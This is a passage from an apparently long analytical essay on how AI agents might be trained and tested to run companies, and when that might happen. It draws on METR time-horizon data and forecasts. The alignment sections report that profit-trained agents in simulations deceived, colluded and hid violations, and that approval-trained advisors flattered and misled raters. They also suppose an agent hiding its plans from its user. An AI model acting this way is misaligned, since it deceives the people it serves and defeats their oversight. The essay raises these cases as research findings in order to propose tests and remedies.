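Alignment training can also look more successful than it is. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of a test improved the test score without improving conduct elsewhere. They had to try several datasets before finding one that worked more broadly. A board can't tell from a good test score which kind of training its agent received, so it needs tests that are set in its own business and that the developer has never seen.

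Developers can also prepare a model for the role before they fine-tune it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules the models should follow, and found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values depending on those documents. For an executive agent, the documents could explain what a company owes its creditors and why it shouldn't hide losses from them.

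An executive agent would also direct other agents. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive shared many of its subordinate's blind spots, so a company should test the whole team as well as the agent in charge.

### Whether the methods that work are the hardest to align

Byrnes thinks the safer methods can't produce the AI founder that people want to build, because no records exist for a business that nobody has tried. He believes human founders' brains manage without such records by using a form of reinforcement learning, and he expects developers to keep trying other methods until one works. If only reinforcement learning works, advising developers to avoid it means advising them not to build the agent.

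Such an agent would also be hard to supervise. Byrnes estimates that about a billion ideas have passed through his head, and that his brain rated each one as motivating or not. People couldn't rate so many thoughts for an AI, and they wouldn't understand most of them. With a method like MONA, an overseer could still reward the agent's proposals, but would not see how the agent arrived at them.

Dearnaley replied that imitation could achieve the same results more predictably. A developer would turn the reinforcement learning score into a pass-or-fail test, use it to label a large set of recorded attempts, train a model to predict the attempts and their labels, and then have the model generate only passes. This training doesn't reward the model for finding the scorer's largest errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good strategies, the top-scoring one looked about 32% better than it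 was, but those in the top half would look only 8% better on average. Byrnes answered that a truly new business would lack those recorded attempts.

Other commenters doubted that the two methods differ so sharply. One argued that a model trained to predict responses people like could learn flattery just as easily as a model trained on ratings. Another thought Dearnaley had exaggerated the danger of reinforcement learning, since it strengthens behavior the model already shows and doesn't normally make the model plan to maximize its score.

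If an agent keeps learning after its developers have tested it, its understanding of its goals can change. One commenter imagined an agent told to make its user money without breaking the law. The agent might conclude that it has to hide its plans because the user would dislike how it was making the money.

Byrnes's argument applies most strongly to founders of new kinds of business. Most boards want someone to run an existing company well, and imitation, transfer and process-based supervision may be enough for that. Competition could still push companies toward agents trained on profit, but the vending simulations don't show that misconduct reliably raises profit. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Fable 5 colluded more often than Opus 5 and averaged about half its balance.

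Developers will probably combine several routes, and later training can undo the effects of earlier training, as training on mathematics did in Maini and colleagues' experiment. A company should therefore repeat its alignment tests after the last stage of training.

| Route | Main risk | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating executives from transcripts or logs | The agent copies dishonest or unwise conduct | Maini and colleagues reduced harmful answers with tags, but nobody has tested labels on executives' records | Label bad passages during pretraining, steer with the labels, and add good examples |
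| Training an advisor on approval | It flatters or manipulates the people who rate it | Models misled hurried human judges and targeted susceptible simulated users | Have someone other than the advised executive rate the advice |
| Training on profit in a simulated or real company | It deceives, colludes and hides violations | El and Zou found mixed effects of training, and Andon Labs found misconduct under instructions to maximize profit | Reward decisions before their results arrive, as Farquhar and colleagues propose |
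| Transfer from other tasks | Good conduct does not carry over to the role | Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude 4 behaved worse with tools than in chats | Teach the reasons for good conduct, and test the agent in unfamiliar business situations |
| Learning on the job | The agent's goals change after testing | Arguments, but no experiment with an executive agent | Repeat the tests after each update, and reduce the agent's authority until it passes |

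## How long each route would take

A company that prepares an AI executive by first using it as an advisor has to wait for real decisions to produce results, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of that delay. A developer who relies on transfer doesn't have to wait for those results, but doesn't know how good a general model has to become. Forecasters mostly estimate how long this second route would take by extrapolating from benchmarks, which measure something quite different from running a company.

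### What the advisor route waits for

Suppose executives take a months to start using the advisor for real decisions. The company then completes k rounds of training. In each round it records decisions for c months, waits L months for the results of the last ones, and takes r months to retrain and test the advisor. The total time is

T = a + k(c + L + r)

If results take 18 months and there are three rounds, the waiting alone takes 54 months, so a company that began in December 2026 would finish in June 2031 at the earliest. If adoption takes a year, and each round adds six months of recording and three of retraining to the 18-month wait, the total is 12 + 3 × 27 = 93 months, so the company would finish in September 2034. These inputs are illustrative, and a year for adoption may be optimistic, since the executives surveyed around the start of 2026 used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

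The rounds have to run one after another because a retrained advisor gives different advice, which leads executives to make decisions that aren't in the earlier log. The company has to wait for the first version's results before it can build the second version, and it has to build the second version before it can see how that version's plans turn out.

The wait varies a great deal with the kind of decision.

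| Decision | Assumed wait for a result | Waiting over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Price change | 1 month | 3 months |
| Senior appointment | 1 year | 3 years |
| New product line | 18 months | 4.5 years |
| Large acquisition | 3 years | 9 years |

On these assumptions, an advisor could go through all three rounds on prices before anyone could judge the first senior appointment it recommended.

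Adding companies would reduce noise without shortening the wait for results. A hundred companies using the same advisor would produce a hundred times as many decisions, and the random error in their average result would fall to about a tenth. This matters when a comparison can take thousands of firm-years, but a decision whose result takes 18 months to appear would still take 18 months to evaluate. The companies could save some time by testing several versions of the advisor at once, because they could then make in one round a choice that would take a single company several. But no version could learn from another's results until they came in.

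Early indicators shorten the wait. If the company uses customer retention after three months instead of profit after 18, three rounds involve nine months of waiting. But indicators add error, so the company needs more decisions to detect an improvement. Suppose better advice improves the final result by d standard deviations but the indicator by only ρd, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The number of decisions needed is proportional to 1/d², so relying on the indicator multiplies it by 1/ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, the company needs four times as many decisions, and with 0.3 it needs 11 times as many. Other companies could supply the extra decisions, but more data can't correct an indicator that is consistently wrong in one direction, such as early sales that the advisor has raised by recommending discounts.

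A company could also train the AI advisor on an executive's edits and reasons as soon as the executive writes them. That might produce a passable imitation of the executive within months, but the advisor wouldn't learn which of the executive's decisions were good.

### What sets the pace of the other routes

In a simulated company, an agent can practice thousands of acquisitions quickly. Checking whether the simulator predicts how new acquisitions turn out takes longer, because the developer has to wait for the results of real ones.

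Before an agent can learn on the job, someone has to invent a suitable method, and nobody can schedule that. The agent would then learn only as fast as its own company's results came in. Copies at different companies could pool their experience, but they would face the same limit as a hundred companies sharing an advisor.

The transfer route will take as long as general models take to become good enough for an executive role. Developers improve these models for customers who want them for software and office work, so the timing doesn't depend on any company recording its executives.

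### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of general progress, called the "time horizon." METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the time a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The term does not refer to the wait between a decision and its result.

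To find that length, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

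Progress has been much faster than METR first projected. The original trend pointed to a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030, according to a January note for METR (2026). Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach one month in about seven months, in mid-2027.

The speed of the trend is more certain than any one model's estimated time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The data are weakest for long tasks. In the January 2026 version of its test, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the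 rest. METR has since added longer tasks.

The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can do may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is a similar easy stretch, or a hard one, between a month and five years.

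### Why a time horizon is not a date for an AI executive

Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, or 250 times a 40-hour week. Getting from one week to five years takes eight doublings, which would take 29 months at the current pace and end in spring 2029. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take until mid-2031. METR's tasks are unlike a chief executive's job, so neither date is a forecast of when an AI could do that job.

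METR's standard set consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. Each task is self-contained and requires no interaction with people. According to the January note, there is therefore no right answer to what a three-year time horizon would mean. It might mean that an AI could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or that it could do the whole project alone. The difference is large for a chief executive, who spends much of the week getting information and agreement from other people.

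METR's original 2025 study scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and real-time coordination, to try to measure how far they are from ordinary work. The average task had about three of the 16 and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. An executive's job would surely score near the top of that scale. Models did worse on the messier tasks, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones.

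The comparison is also with people new to the work. METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, because the testers know nothing about the project beforehand. To show why this matters, Epoch AI pointed out that a model in 2025 could already write a reasonable email but didn't know what the sender had agreed with the recipient over coffee. An executive's letter to an unhappy investor depends even more on earlier conversations.

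Executives also need to succeed more than half the time. If β is about 1, as it was for the models Epoch AI looked at, the formula for p(t) can be turned around to give the longest task a model completes with reliability p:

t = h(1 − p)/p

A model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% time horizon of 10 hours and a 99% time horizon of about 24 minutes. The 99% figure is only a rough guide. A METR researcher says that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, far more than METR has.

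Models perform much worse on work inside AI companies than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the current pace it would delay the 2029 date to late 2030. Naam finds that the gap has been widening, which would delay the date further.

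Some tasks in METR's November update come closer to executive judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) had seen Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, a mistake that can misdirect a whole company when a chief executive makes it.

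The time horizon the job requires is also unclear. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up. Much of an executive's year consists of decisions that people could also divide up. The difficult part is keeping those decisions consistent with a strategy and changing the strategy when it fails, and nobody has measured how long a task that would be by METR's standard.

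### Whether faster AI research brings the date closer

AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

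Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Faster research would barely shorten the advisor route. In the 93-month example, doubling the speed of retraining and testing saves four and a half months in total, because customers don't decide any sooner. The transfer route could benefit much more. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work.

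This difference in speed is a problem for a company that starts on the advisor route now. At the current pace, time horizons would double 15 times in 54 months. Even if progress slows greatly, the general model of 2031 may outperform the company's carefully trained successor before the third round ends. The company could still use its log of decisions and results to test any model it considered appointing.

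### Whether AI could learn the job from less data

The research organization Forethought argues that data shortages would not stop AI from quickly automating most work. Its argument depends on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve one another without needing many more chips. Those systems would invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. A thousand people in each job could then record their screens and surroundings for four months, giving the AI more than 300 years of experience in that job.

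Forethought argues that a learning method invented for coding could also work in an office, because learning methods generalize well even though trained models generalize badly. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can train a network to master either game. Similarly, human learning evolved on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

A thousand chief executives could produce 333 years of recordings in four months, but those recordings would show the results of price changes and hardly any results of acquisitions, which take longer to appear. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. But people become chief executives without seeing thousands of mergers. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person might need only old company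 records and some months shadowing an executive, which would avoid most of the 54-month wait.

However, better learning can't remove the luck in a company's profits. Even a perfect learner would need more informative evidence, such as the reasons people gave and what happened to individual customers.

Companies may also refuse to share their data. Forethought expects AI developers to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model for each company so that rivals gain nothing. It acknowledges that refusing can still be profitable. In its example, three food companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the company that refused could keep $4 of that because its data would be the scarce input.

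Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, but it doesn't date the explosion itself. It thinks data shortages could significantly delay when AI takes over AI research, since there are few examples of good research judgment to learn from. A commenter objected that the explosion might require the ability to learn from few examples, which it is supposed to produce, because keeping up good judgment in a changing field may already depend on that ability. Current models haven't started an explosion, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested in September, could fully automate AI research.

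### Whether data or organizations will hold AI back

The forecaster Ege Erdil doubts that such an explosion will happen. In 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten. Erdil argued that AI research needs experiments and real-world data as well as ideas, so a lack of experiments and data would soon limit the gains from adding millions of AI researchers. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI software progress would become ten times faster for some months without a large increase in computing power.

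Erdil expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, so METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against his view. But a doubling is far short of a tenfold increase.

Part of Erdil's case also doesn't apply to executives. Erdil assumes that AI will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, which would seriously limit the automation of hundreds of millions of jobs, but a few thousand AI chief executives would need only a tiny share of the world's computers. The shortage of real-world data applies fully, perhaps more than for any other office job. Erdil's estimate also covers only work people can do remotely, whereas chief executives spend most of their working time face to face.

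In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does work that a computer can check and how well it does open-ended work. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

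Their view fits large listed companies well. Even if a suitable model were available now, a board would want to watch it for years before giving it more authority, and the law would still require people to certify the accounts. Their view fits the first AI-run companies less well, because a founder who owns a whole business can hand it over without persuading anyone. Andon Labs had an agent managing a shop about a year after its first experiment with an office refrigerator. If such companies began to win customers from ordinary ones, boards might change their minds faster than they did with earlier technologies, as Forethought expects in competitive industries.

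These forecasts may conflict less than they appear to. AI could be capable of running a company in 2031, run a few small ones in 2032, and still rarely run large ones in 2045.

### Forecasts of AI-run companies

Few forecasts name a date for an AI that runs a business. In the 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months by selling goods online. He thought an AI would manage this with minor human help within a year, and probably with none in three to five years. The first deadline passed in 2024, and the second falls between 2026 and 2028. The 2026 trials with real businesses give little sign that success is close. All 15 companies in Andon Labs' latest trial lost money, though each had only $1,000 and 77 hours.

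In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that a billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026. That company would still have a person in charge, so even if the prediction came true, it would show only that AI can replace the staff.

The three-month deadline has also passed for Luna's forecast that Andon Labs' gift shop would make a profit, and after five months the shop had less money than it started with.

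Forecasters have made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress, on tasks that a computer can score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of about a work week is near the top of Cotra's range. These few forecasts don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to use the speed of software progress to predict when an AI will run a profitable company.

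### What would change the estimate

Several observations over the next year or two would be more informative than another doubling of the time horizon.

| What to watch | Suggests an earlier date | Suggests a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | METR's staff start using evaluations that models design | Scores on checkable tasks rise and these don't |
| Internal work at AI companies | Time horizons there catch up with benchmark estimates | The 33-fold gap keeps widening |
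| Trials with real businesses | Over several months, agents earn as much as people given the same money | People make a profit and agents don't |
| Learning from few examples | A model masters an unfamiliar job after months of shadowing one person | New skills still require thousands of examples |
| Early indicators | They predict 18-month results for decisions made on an AI's advice | They stop predicting once the advisor trains on them |

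The trials with real businesses would provide the most direct evidence and be among the cheapest to run. Hong's tests at Epoch AI could give an earlier signal, since they involve judgment and take days instead of months. If a model met Epoch's employee standard on research tasks as well as on data analysis, that would be more reason to think general training can teach judgment. If models kept failing the research tasks while their time horizons grew from a week to several months, a company would have a stronger case for starting its decision log despite the wait.
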